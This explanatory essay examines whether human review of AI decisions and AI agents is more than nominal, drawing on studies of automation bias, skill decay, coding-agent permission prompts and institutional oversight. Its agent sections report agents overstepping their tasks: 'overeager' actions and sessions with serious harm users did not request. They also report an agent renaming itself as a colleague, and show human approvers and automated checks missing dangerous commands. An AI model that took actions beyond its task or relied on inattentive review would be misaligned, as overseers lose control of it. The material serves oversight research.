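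This suggests that a reviewer's average catch rate may be a poor guide to how often she catches unusual errors. Ruth may spot a museum that the software has misclassified as an extremist, because she sees that error every month, but overlook a closure caused by a date in an unfamiliar format. Reading a file differs from searching an image, though, and she may notice an odd date because it is unfamiliar.

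### Less effort with better advice

Reviewers may also pay less attention because they see less reason to make an effort. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications with advice from an AI system, and randomly gave some recruiters a more accurate system than others. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each application, followed the advice more readily and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one.

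Better advice led to worse decisions because the recruiters' loss of effort outweighed the improvement in the software. But if the software improves enough, a reviewer who follows it blindly will make fewer errors than one who works hard with a poor system. Paul, using software that is right 99.8% of the time, would be more accurate than Omar working alone. The experiment's main lesson for oversight is that an organisation can't assume its reviewers will work as hard after an upgrade as before.

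### Skills that decay

Airline pilots are a good group for studying skill loss, because they fly mostly with automation but must be able to fly without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising an instrument failure.

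This only partly supports Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate as well. It is worrying for reviewers, whose work is almost all mental. Pilots who thought about unrelated things more often while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on the mental tasks, which suggests a link between attention and skill. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they could not show how much skill a pilot had lost or whether some had never been good at these tasks.

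The best-known recent evidence of decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, covering 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations, compared how often doctors found adenomas without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

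A fall of six percentage points could leave some cancers unprevented. But the study was observational, and Sánchez treats such before-and-after comparisons as grounds for further research because other things may have changed at the same time. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if the AI system caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Someone used to seeing markers around suspicious spots may search less actively without them, and might recover after a few days.

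A Norwegian trial gives reason to doubt that such a loss is general. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI system, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

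| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI system helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to keep some of the improvement, but neither group improved or worsened significantly between the first phase and the last.

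Among the trial's experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in the *Lancet* study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval. The trial is therefore evidence against a loss of that size among these doctors, but it was small and could have missed a smaller loss.

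The trial has weaknesses similar to those of the earlier study. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the patients' reasons for having a colonoscopy changed over time. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI system than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Most importantly, the doctors used the system only for months, so the trial can't show what happens after ten years.

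### Skills that never form

Someone who learns a job with AI assistance has no earlier skill to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The assistant didn't make developers significantly faster at the tasks.

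The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill developers need to review programs written by AI. But people who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or asked it about the code it had produced, learned more than those who just let it write the program. The experiment covered a single session with one library, so it can't show how using an assistant affects developers' skills over the long term.

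Learners can also benefit from AI assistance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who began their colonoscopy training with an AI system later scored better on quality measures. This was a retrospective study of only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

The contrast may arise because a marker on a screen shows a trainee where to look, and she then sees the polyp for herself, whereas a finished program doesn't show a developer how to write one. If that is right, a new reviewer on the account platform would learn more from software that highlights suspicious payments than from software that displays only "close" or "keep".

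### Ten thousand accounts

Suppose that the platform's software was once wrong in 2% of cases, and that Ruth caught 90% of its errors. The developers then reduce its error rate to 0.2%. Errors are now rarer than cancers in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four per 1,000 women in North America. Ruth's catch rate falls to 40%, but she still overturns 0.5% of the sound recommendations. For 10,000 accounts, the average results are:

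| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the software | 200 | 20 |
| Errors Ruth corrects | 180 | 8 |
| Errors Ruth misses | 20 | 12 |
| Sound recommendations Ruth overturns | 49 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions with Ruth | 69 | 62 |
| Wrong decisions without Ruth | 200 | 20 |

Account holders are safer than before. Missed errors have fallen from 20 to 12, and total wrong decisions from 69 to 62. But Ruth's review, which used to prevent a net 131 wrong decisions, now adds 42. The gain comes entirely from the software, which has improved more than her review has worsened. Anyone who looks only at the totals will wrongly conclude that the platform's oversight is working.

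Ruth's approval also provides less assurance than it did. With the old software, a recommendation had a 2% chance of being wrong before she saw it and about a 0.2% chance after she confirmed it, a tenfold reduction. With the new software, her approval reduces the risk only from 0.2% to about 0.12%. Baum and Laux describe an overseer who watches without intervening as certifying the output, but how much assurance this certification gives depends on how likely the overseer is to notice a defect.

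Her review now causes more wrong decisions than it prevents, mainly because the software makes so few errors and less because her attention has faded. Even if she still caught 90% of the errors, she would correct 18 of them and overturn 50 sound recommendations, adding 32 wrong decisions overall. At a catch rate of 40%, she reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the software is wrong in more than about 1.2% of cases. She makes about six false overrides for every error she corrects, so her review could still be worthwhile if a missed error did more than about six times as much harm as a false override.

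This result depends heavily on the assumption that false overrides stay at 0.5%. If Ruth had only raised her threshold for overriding the software, as people do when targets are rare, she would also overturn fewer sound recommendations. In the standard model, a reviewer with her original sensitivity of 3.9 and a catch rate of 40% would overturn less than one sound recommendation in 10,000 accounts. About 12 wrong decisions would remain, fewer than the software would make alone, so her review would be largely nominal but would not make the outcome worse.

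The example therefore implies that Ruth has also become worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones, with her sensitivity falling from 3.9 to about 2.3. That could happen if she skims the files or has forgotten how to interpret them.

### Does it matter if people lose the skill?

Reliable tools have made many skills unnecessary without doing much harm. Few accountants can add long columns of figures as fast as their predecessors could, and their clients are no worse off. If software makes better decisions about the platform's accounts than Ruth ever did, one could argue that the platform should spend its money on better software rather than on maintaining her skill.

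Preserving skill can also harm the people affected by the decisions. Suppose Ruth, at her best, gets 60 of 1,000 accounts wrong when working alone, while the new software gets 2 wrong. If the platform keeps her in practice by letting her decide 1,000 accounts without the software, about 58 more people receive a wrong decision. The platform can avoid this by having her practise on old cases whose outcomes can no longer change, but it then pays her for work that helps nobody immediately.

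The opposing argument is that a system can be reliable on average and still fail badly. Suppose a faulty update occasionally makes the software wrong on 10% of a batch of 10,000 accounts, and nobody else notices in time. Ruth would correct 400 of the 1,000 errors at a catch rate of 40%, and 900 at her old rate of 90%. Her review adds errors in ordinary batches, so it reduces the total only if such faults are common enough. They would have to affect about 11% of batches at the lower catch rate, but less than 4% would be enough at the higher rate. A skilled reviewer can therefore be worth employing when faults are too rare to justify an unskilled one.

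This assumes that her catch rate stays the same during the fault. If she was only inattentive, a sudden rise in obvious errors might make her more careful, as it did for the flight simulator participants, but it won't help if she has lost the skill.

During an outage, people need to be able to do the whole job themselves, not detect a failure, because everyone notices when the software stops. How much this matters depends on whether the work can wait. The account platform can postpone closures for a day, but a hospital has to treat emergencies as they arrive. Bainbridge makes a similar distinction between a plant that can shut down automatically at little cost and an aircraft, which has to stay in the air.

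Human skill can't help with every emergency. Bainbridge argues that only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that develops within seconds and without warning. If engineers can't provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. Preserving skill is most useful where failures develop slowly enough for a person to act and the organisation can't simply stop operating.

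Changed conditions are harder to deal with than an outage because they may not set off an alarm. Fraudsters adopt new methods, or a hospital starts treating different patients, while the software keeps producing confident answers. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when researchers tested it independently and found a problem that routine use had not revealed. The model scored 0.63 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it would assign the first a higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

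Bainbridge saw a similar danger in industrial plants, where automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and hide it until it can no longer be controlled. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. When a system doesn't, someone has to be able to recognize a correct answer, but that person needn't review every case. Most of the doctors and students who classified heart sounds didn't notice that their AI system had become unreliable, although they examined every recording. A few specialists who regularly decide a sample of cases without the software might discover such a change sooner than a much larger group of reviewers who confirm its recommendations all day.

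An organisation therefore has a stronger reason to preserve skill than its individual reviewers do, and it has reason to act early. A platform can replace faulty software within hours if it has kept the previous version, but it may need years to train people to judge accounts without the software, and it will have nobody to teach them if the last skilled reviewers have left. The software's good record is weak evidence that the platform will never need those people, because the software achieved it under conditions that have since changed.

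## Do people who approve AI agents' actions control them?

AI agents act through tools, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards one goal, so a person can approve every step and still not know whether the task is going well. Software developers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, and most of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from programming.

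### Prompts, reviews and interruptions

Suppose the account platform asks a coding agent to write a feature that suspends suspicious accounts for a week instead of closing them. Dana, the developer in charge, can answer permission prompts, in which the agent shows her a command or file change before making it and continues only if she approves. In Baum and Laux's terms, this makes her a gate. But unlike Ruth, who confirms a decision about an account, Dana approves one step towards a result that doesn't exist yet. A command that deletes a folder may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the agent put there 20 steps earlier.

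Dana can also review the finished changes. This is closest to confirming a single recommendation, because she accepts or rejects one piece of work. But the changes may run to thousands of lines, and she has to understand what the code should do before she can find a fault. Rejecting them also can't undo actions outside the code, such as an email the agent has already sent to account holders.

Finally, Dana can interrupt the agent while it works. This makes her a switch, since the agent continues unless she stops it. Unlike Ruth, who knows when a recommendation is waiting, Dana has to decide when to check on the agent. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) therefore studies work with coding agents as supervisory control, an engineering term for directing a machine that does much of a task by itself.

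Errors in long tasks often begin well before they are visible in the result. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error that caused the failure typically occurred in the first fifth of the run, and in 72% of runs some message or observation contradicted it before the end. In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for the remaining 81 turns. A person approving each step might have questioned the new name, but would have seen nothing odd in a request to keep waiting. A language model annotated the runs. No human supervised the agents, so the results show where a person could have noticed an error but not how often one would.

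### Approving 97% of prompts

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts out of habit. But most of the commands are probably safe, and an approval rate alone doesn't show whether users approve out of habit or with good reason.

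Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 97%, because a developer may reject a sound plan simply because she prefers another, but she has little reason to refuse a safe command. The 97% also excludes commands that never produce a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

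Tests with seeded errors provide better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for Anthropic and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic offers as a replacement for the prompts, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Research on vigilance has found similar declines.

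The testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%.

This test may exaggerate how badly developers do, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and developers have more reason to read commands that could destroy their own work. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, and doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. It also found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions involved serious harm that users hadn't explicitly requested. However, this comparison included only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, a model graded the sessions, and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode.

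The case for replacing the prompts also depends on how carefully people would otherwise answer them. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

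### Confident reviewers who missed defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people who knew Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that automatic checks detected, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

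Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply accepted the code. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 cases.

| What participants did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the task required | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's particular risks | 40 |
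| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without following this path. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not have. A participant could therefore run ten tests on cancelled charges, and look diligent in the records, without finding the defect.

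Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This doesn't prove that extra time helps people find defects, since fixing one also takes time.

After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although their confidence hardly changed. Some could evidently have found such defects earlier but hadn't looked in the right places, though practice may also have helped. A visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so further research is needed to confirm the drop.

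The 39% also depends heavily on the defects chosen, because the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. People might do better on work they care about, since one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. They might do worse where defects are rarer than in the experiment, in which a third of the tasks contained a silent one.

### Do experienced users stop paying attention?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

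These users may have tired of the prompts and stopped checking, or they may have stopped approving harmless steps so they could watch for trouble. Anthropic favours the second explanation because interruptions increase along with automatic approval. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

If users had merely stopped paying attention, they should interrupt less, so the increase counts against that explanation. But it is weak evidence of better monitoring. A user who receives prompts can object by refusing one, while a user who has turned them off has to interrupt. Suppose that everyone, new or experienced, interrupts 1% of turns in sessions with prompts and 21% in sessions without them. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, the overall rates are:

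- new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%
- experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

These match the reported rates, although nobody has become more attentive. The gap between 1% and 21% is implausibly large, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Separate interruption rates for sessions with and without prompts would show how much of the increase this explains.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. Anthropic had Claude, its language model, classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. More interruptions are not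 always a good sign, either. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test of whether using agents teaches people to oversee them. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. This suggests that skill in the work matters more for overseeing an agent than experience with agents does, although an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit from that experience.

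In interviews before the experiment, one user admitted to not examining much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". People who monitor this way will notice a crash or a failed check, but not a defect that causes neither. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced developers and found that 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones.

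If people catch few dangerous commands when they answer approval prompts, turning the prompts off is a sensible way to save effort. But nobody has shown that people then use the attention they save to find errors elsewhere.

### How laboratories grade human involvement

AI companies also use agents to develop new AI systems, and some publish figures on how much of this work people still do. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 to AL5:

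- AL0: AI takes no part in the work.
- AL3: AI collaborates, and can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI "leads", which means that it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.
- AL5: AI works fully autonomously, with no human in the loop.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

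Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Internal records can easily mislead. If an engineer writes "Claude fixed it" after rewriting half the code herself, a model that reads only her message will overstate Claude's part.

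A "leads" rating describes who did the work, not how well anyone supervised it. Suppose Ruth and Paul each tell an agent to improve the account software. Ruth tests the result and rejects a change that would have closed the museum's account, while Paul accepts everything unread. Both tasks could count as AL4, but Paul's supervision had no effect on the result, so his task is effectively AL5. The boundary between the top two levels therefore depends on whether the supervision is substantive, which the index doesn't measure.

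Other figures suggest that people could read only a small share of the agents' work. About 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity each week, or one to two in every 1,000, and passes about 50 to human reviewers. The reviewers therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts. The staff who assign the tasks also check results, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. This suggests that people still review the code but are under pressure to do it faster.

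OpenAI has reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's September 2026 article *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A task in which a person steps in once could still count as one that AI "leads", so this figure doesn't mean that OpenAI supervises its agents more closely than Anthropic does.

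The figure also does not show how often supervision changed a result. An agent might have recovered without help, as some did in the simulated online shop. In addition, the figure covers only successful tasks. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and 60 succeed, 33 of them after a human intervened. Of the 40 failures, 10 might have succeeded if nobody had redirected the agent, and another 10 if someone had corrected it in time. OpenAI could report the same "more than half" whether or not those 20 cases existed.

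It is harder still to know how often supervision should have changed a result, because someone would first have to find out which finished tasks were wrong. A defective task counts as a success until someone discovers the defect.

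## What makes review more than nominal?

An organisation whose review turns out to be nominal can change how its reviewers work, add reviewers, check the system in some other way, or stop claiming that a person decides. Reviewers fail for different reasons, so no single remedy suits all of them. For example, hiding the system's recommendation may help a reviewer who would otherwise copy it, but not one who can't open the case file.

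### Judging the case first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick acceptance of an answer and push people to think about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "time-outs" before a diagnosis. One version makes the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the system's recommendation, so that she doesn't anchor on it.

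Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people in the United States. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates to replace. A simulated AI system made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In the forcing designs, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. In the comparison designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation.

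| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly where the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices on questions where the AI was wrong, but people who never saw a suggestion did much better on those questions. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions. The improvement where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points, so participants seem to have lost most of that gain on questions where the AI was right. They also found the forcing designs more complex.

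Professionals may respond differently. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. The extra step didn't lengthen the task. But when these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion, which suggests that people can anchor on their own first judgement too.

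Other results conflict. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants' guilt, and wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before their own judgement. But in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants who judged first caught fewer of the final errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

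Differences in ability could explain some of this. Judging first helps Ruth keep her own opinion of the museum's account when the software is wrong, but it also makes the software less likely to correct Omar's mistakes. Time matters too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own independent one, and time pressure increased the AI's influence. An employer who requires reviewers to judge first without giving them more time may therefore gain little.

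Requiring Paul to enter a decision before he sees the software's proposal wouldn't make him read anything. He could enter "keep" for all 1,000 accounts and then switch to "close" wherever the software proposed it. Every account would end up as it does now, but the records would show 200 reversals and no independent judgement, so they would reveal more than his plain confirmations do.

A gentler option is to change the form of the advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, a biased system strongly influenced participants when it recommended an action, but they kept to their own unbiased decisions when it only flagged a risk of violence.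 Miller (2023) goes further in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, criticising forcing designs because they still explain only the machine's decision. He prefers tools that help people examine their own hypotheses.

Warnings are easier to provide but seem to do little while the advice is on the screen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes a task in which people sorted images with help from a system that was wrong about one type. People who were warned about errors misclassified 32% of those images, compared with 35% for those who weren't warned and 4% for those who had no system. The warning made more difference in the second phase, when the rates were 15% with a warning and 24% without one.

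### Sending reviewers fewer cases

If reviewers lack time, an organisation can send them only the cases where the system is uncertain or a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose Ruth receives the 100 accounts the software is least certain about, and these include 15 of the 20 errors. As before, she catches 90% of errors and overturns 0.5% of sound recommendations. About 7 wrong decisions remain, 5 of them among accounts she never sees. If she reviewed all 1,000 accounts, about 7 would also remain, because she would catch more errors but overturn more sound recommendations. At three minutes per account, selective review takes 5 hours instead of 50.

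It also makes errors less rare. In Ruth's smaller batch, 15% of the recommendations are wrong instead of 2%, which should help because people tend to miss rare targets.

These benefits depend on how well the software's confidence predicts its accuracy. If the two were unrelated, the 100 accounts would contain only 2 errors on average, and almost 19 wrong decisions would remain. Fraudsters also have a reason to learn what raises the software's confidence, since nobody would then review their accounts.

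An organisation can guard against some of this by considering more than how certain the software is. Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much a machine may do alone: the consequences of an action, whether it can be reversed, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an adversary might exploit the system. He proposed them for software security, but they also suit the platform. A week's suspension is easy to undo, whereas permanently closing a trader's account could ruin her business, so a person should review the closure even if the software is 99% certain.

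Earlier review can also help. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes AI-assisted social science in which researchers approve choices that need judgement before they can see the results, so they can't favour a method because they like its answer. The paper credits this workflow with making the research more reliable, but it didn't measure how long the researchers spent on each approval or what they looked at.

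### Returning work to people

Periodic unaided work is meant to restore attention and preserve skill. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a short version in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using a flight simulator like the one in Parasuraman's earlier experiments. During the first 40 minutes, participants detected few failures of the computer that monitored the engine. Some then took over the engine task for ten minutes. After the computer resumed it, they detected significantly more failures. Detection improved whether everyone in a group got the task back on schedule or only those who had been monitoring badly did.

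The experiment consisted of three half-hour sessions, so it is evidence about attention and not about skills that decay over years. If Ruth works unaided, the platform can avoid much of the resulting harm to account holders by logging the software's recommendation without showing it to her, and asking a colleague to look at any case where she and the software disagree before the decision takes effect.

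### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

An organisation that audits only overrides won't find the errors its reviewers confirmed. Paul overrides nothing, so such an audit would examine none of his decisions. If the auditor instead rechecks 200 of his 1,000 confirmations, the sample will contain 4 errors on average, with about a 99% chance of at least one. Ruth confirms about 977 recommendations, of which 2 are wrong, so a sample of 200 has only about a 37% chance of including an error she missed.

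The auditor has to judge these accounts without seeing the earlier decisions. Otherwise, he may confirm Ruth's work as readily as Paul confirms the software's. At three minutes per account, the audit takes ten hours.

Auditing only overrides discourages reviewers from overriding, because the audit may expose a mistaken rejection but not a mistaken acceptance. The Home Office's rule that officials must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, but not for accepting one, has a similar effect. Requiring equal effort to accept or reject removes this bias, however much effort that is.

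The platform could ask reviewers to explain every decision in a sentence, but at 30 seconds each this would add more than eight hours per 1,000 accounts. Asking after a random 5% of decisions, whichever button the reviewer pressed, would add 25 minutes.

Overriding a recommendation shouldn't always be as easy as accepting it. Green says researchers should evaluate measures such as requiring written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Both might be useful with reviewers like Nora and most of the bail judges, whose overrides made decisions worse. An organisation should find out whether its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce before it makes overriding easier.

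### A second reviewer

Two people who make different mistakes should miss fewer errors than one. Suppose a colleague who is as accurate as Ruth reviews the same 1,000 accounts, and their mistakes are independent. The benefit depends on what the platform does when they disagree:

| Rule | Errors missed | Sound recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth alone | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
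| Either can override | 0.2 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Both must agree to override | 3.8 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| A third person settles disagreements and is right 90% of the time | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

A second reviewer makes the results worse if either person can override alone, because the software makes so few errors that extra false overrides outnumber extra corrections. The last rule works best, but it needs another 50 hours of review and a third person to settle about 13 disagreements.

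These figures are all based on the assumption that the two reviewers are independent, which Ghanem treats as a property of the pair rather than of either reviewer. If Ruth and her colleague both read the recommendation first, they may miss the same errors.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000). In simulated flights, crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report, and to follow its directives when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directives, but no less likely to miss unreported events.

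Crew members may have counted on each other to check the automation. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk in the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers, because neither might feel fully responsible. The crew experiment is strong evidence against simply seating two people together, but weaker evidence against having two reviewers judge separately, as the AI Act normally requires for biometric matches. The specialists who checked AI-graded exams for Faas and colleagues wanted to exchange views with peers, and reviewers can still do that once each has recorded a decision.

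### Oversight by institutions

Green doubts that training and better design could fully repair human review. Green's alternative, institutional oversight, requires a government agency to justify a system before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency has to show that the system crosses no "red line". Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, because greater accuracy or better reviewers wouldn't make it just. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

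| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to rely on human oversight must provide evidence that people can do it. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, and monitoring after launch, for instance of racial disparities in overrides. The agency must publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Similarly, a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires city departments to publish a report and obtain the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

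This deals with misplaced blame more directly than any change to a reviewer's screen, because the leaders who chose the system have to defend their choice. But an experiment before launch can't show how reviewers will behave after three years with a reliable system, and an elected council may still approve a bad system. The delay also does harm if the system would have been better than the officials it assists. The proposal is meant for governments, so a private platform would need some other body to approve its software.

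In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux borrows from democratic theory the idea that institutions should be designed on the assumption that the people in them may fail. He applies it to human overseers, whom he distrusts as much as the systems they oversee. His principles include public justification, collective decisions, mandates that expire, and ways to challenge a decision. On the platform, Ruth's appointment might lapse after a year unless someone independent examined her results and renewed it. Laux argues for how institutions should be designed but doesn't measure how much such rules reduce errors.

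Gaube and colleagues connect their real-time, systemic and compliance layers so that a problem found in one can be referred to the others. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides a wrong result, a governance committee restricts the software to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. The systemic layer uses aggregate data, which can reveal unfairness that no single case would show. The team applied its template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which tested whether people could use it to plan oversight but not whether the resulting oversight prevents harm.

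### The case nobody examines

Institutional oversight can work as intended while an individual decision is wrong. Suppose a public body approves software for closing accounts because its decisions are right 98% of the time, and the software then wrongly closes a museum's account. An analyst may discover a month later that the software misjudges historical material, but that mainly helps the next museum. This is a serious defect for anyone who shares Binns's view that each case deserves judgement on its own merits.

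Green's scheme partly meets the objection because it leaves people in charge of decisions that need discretion. The objection also assumes that a reviewer would have examined the case. Paul never looked at the museum's account, so if an institutional check replaced him, the museum would lose only its false belief that he had.

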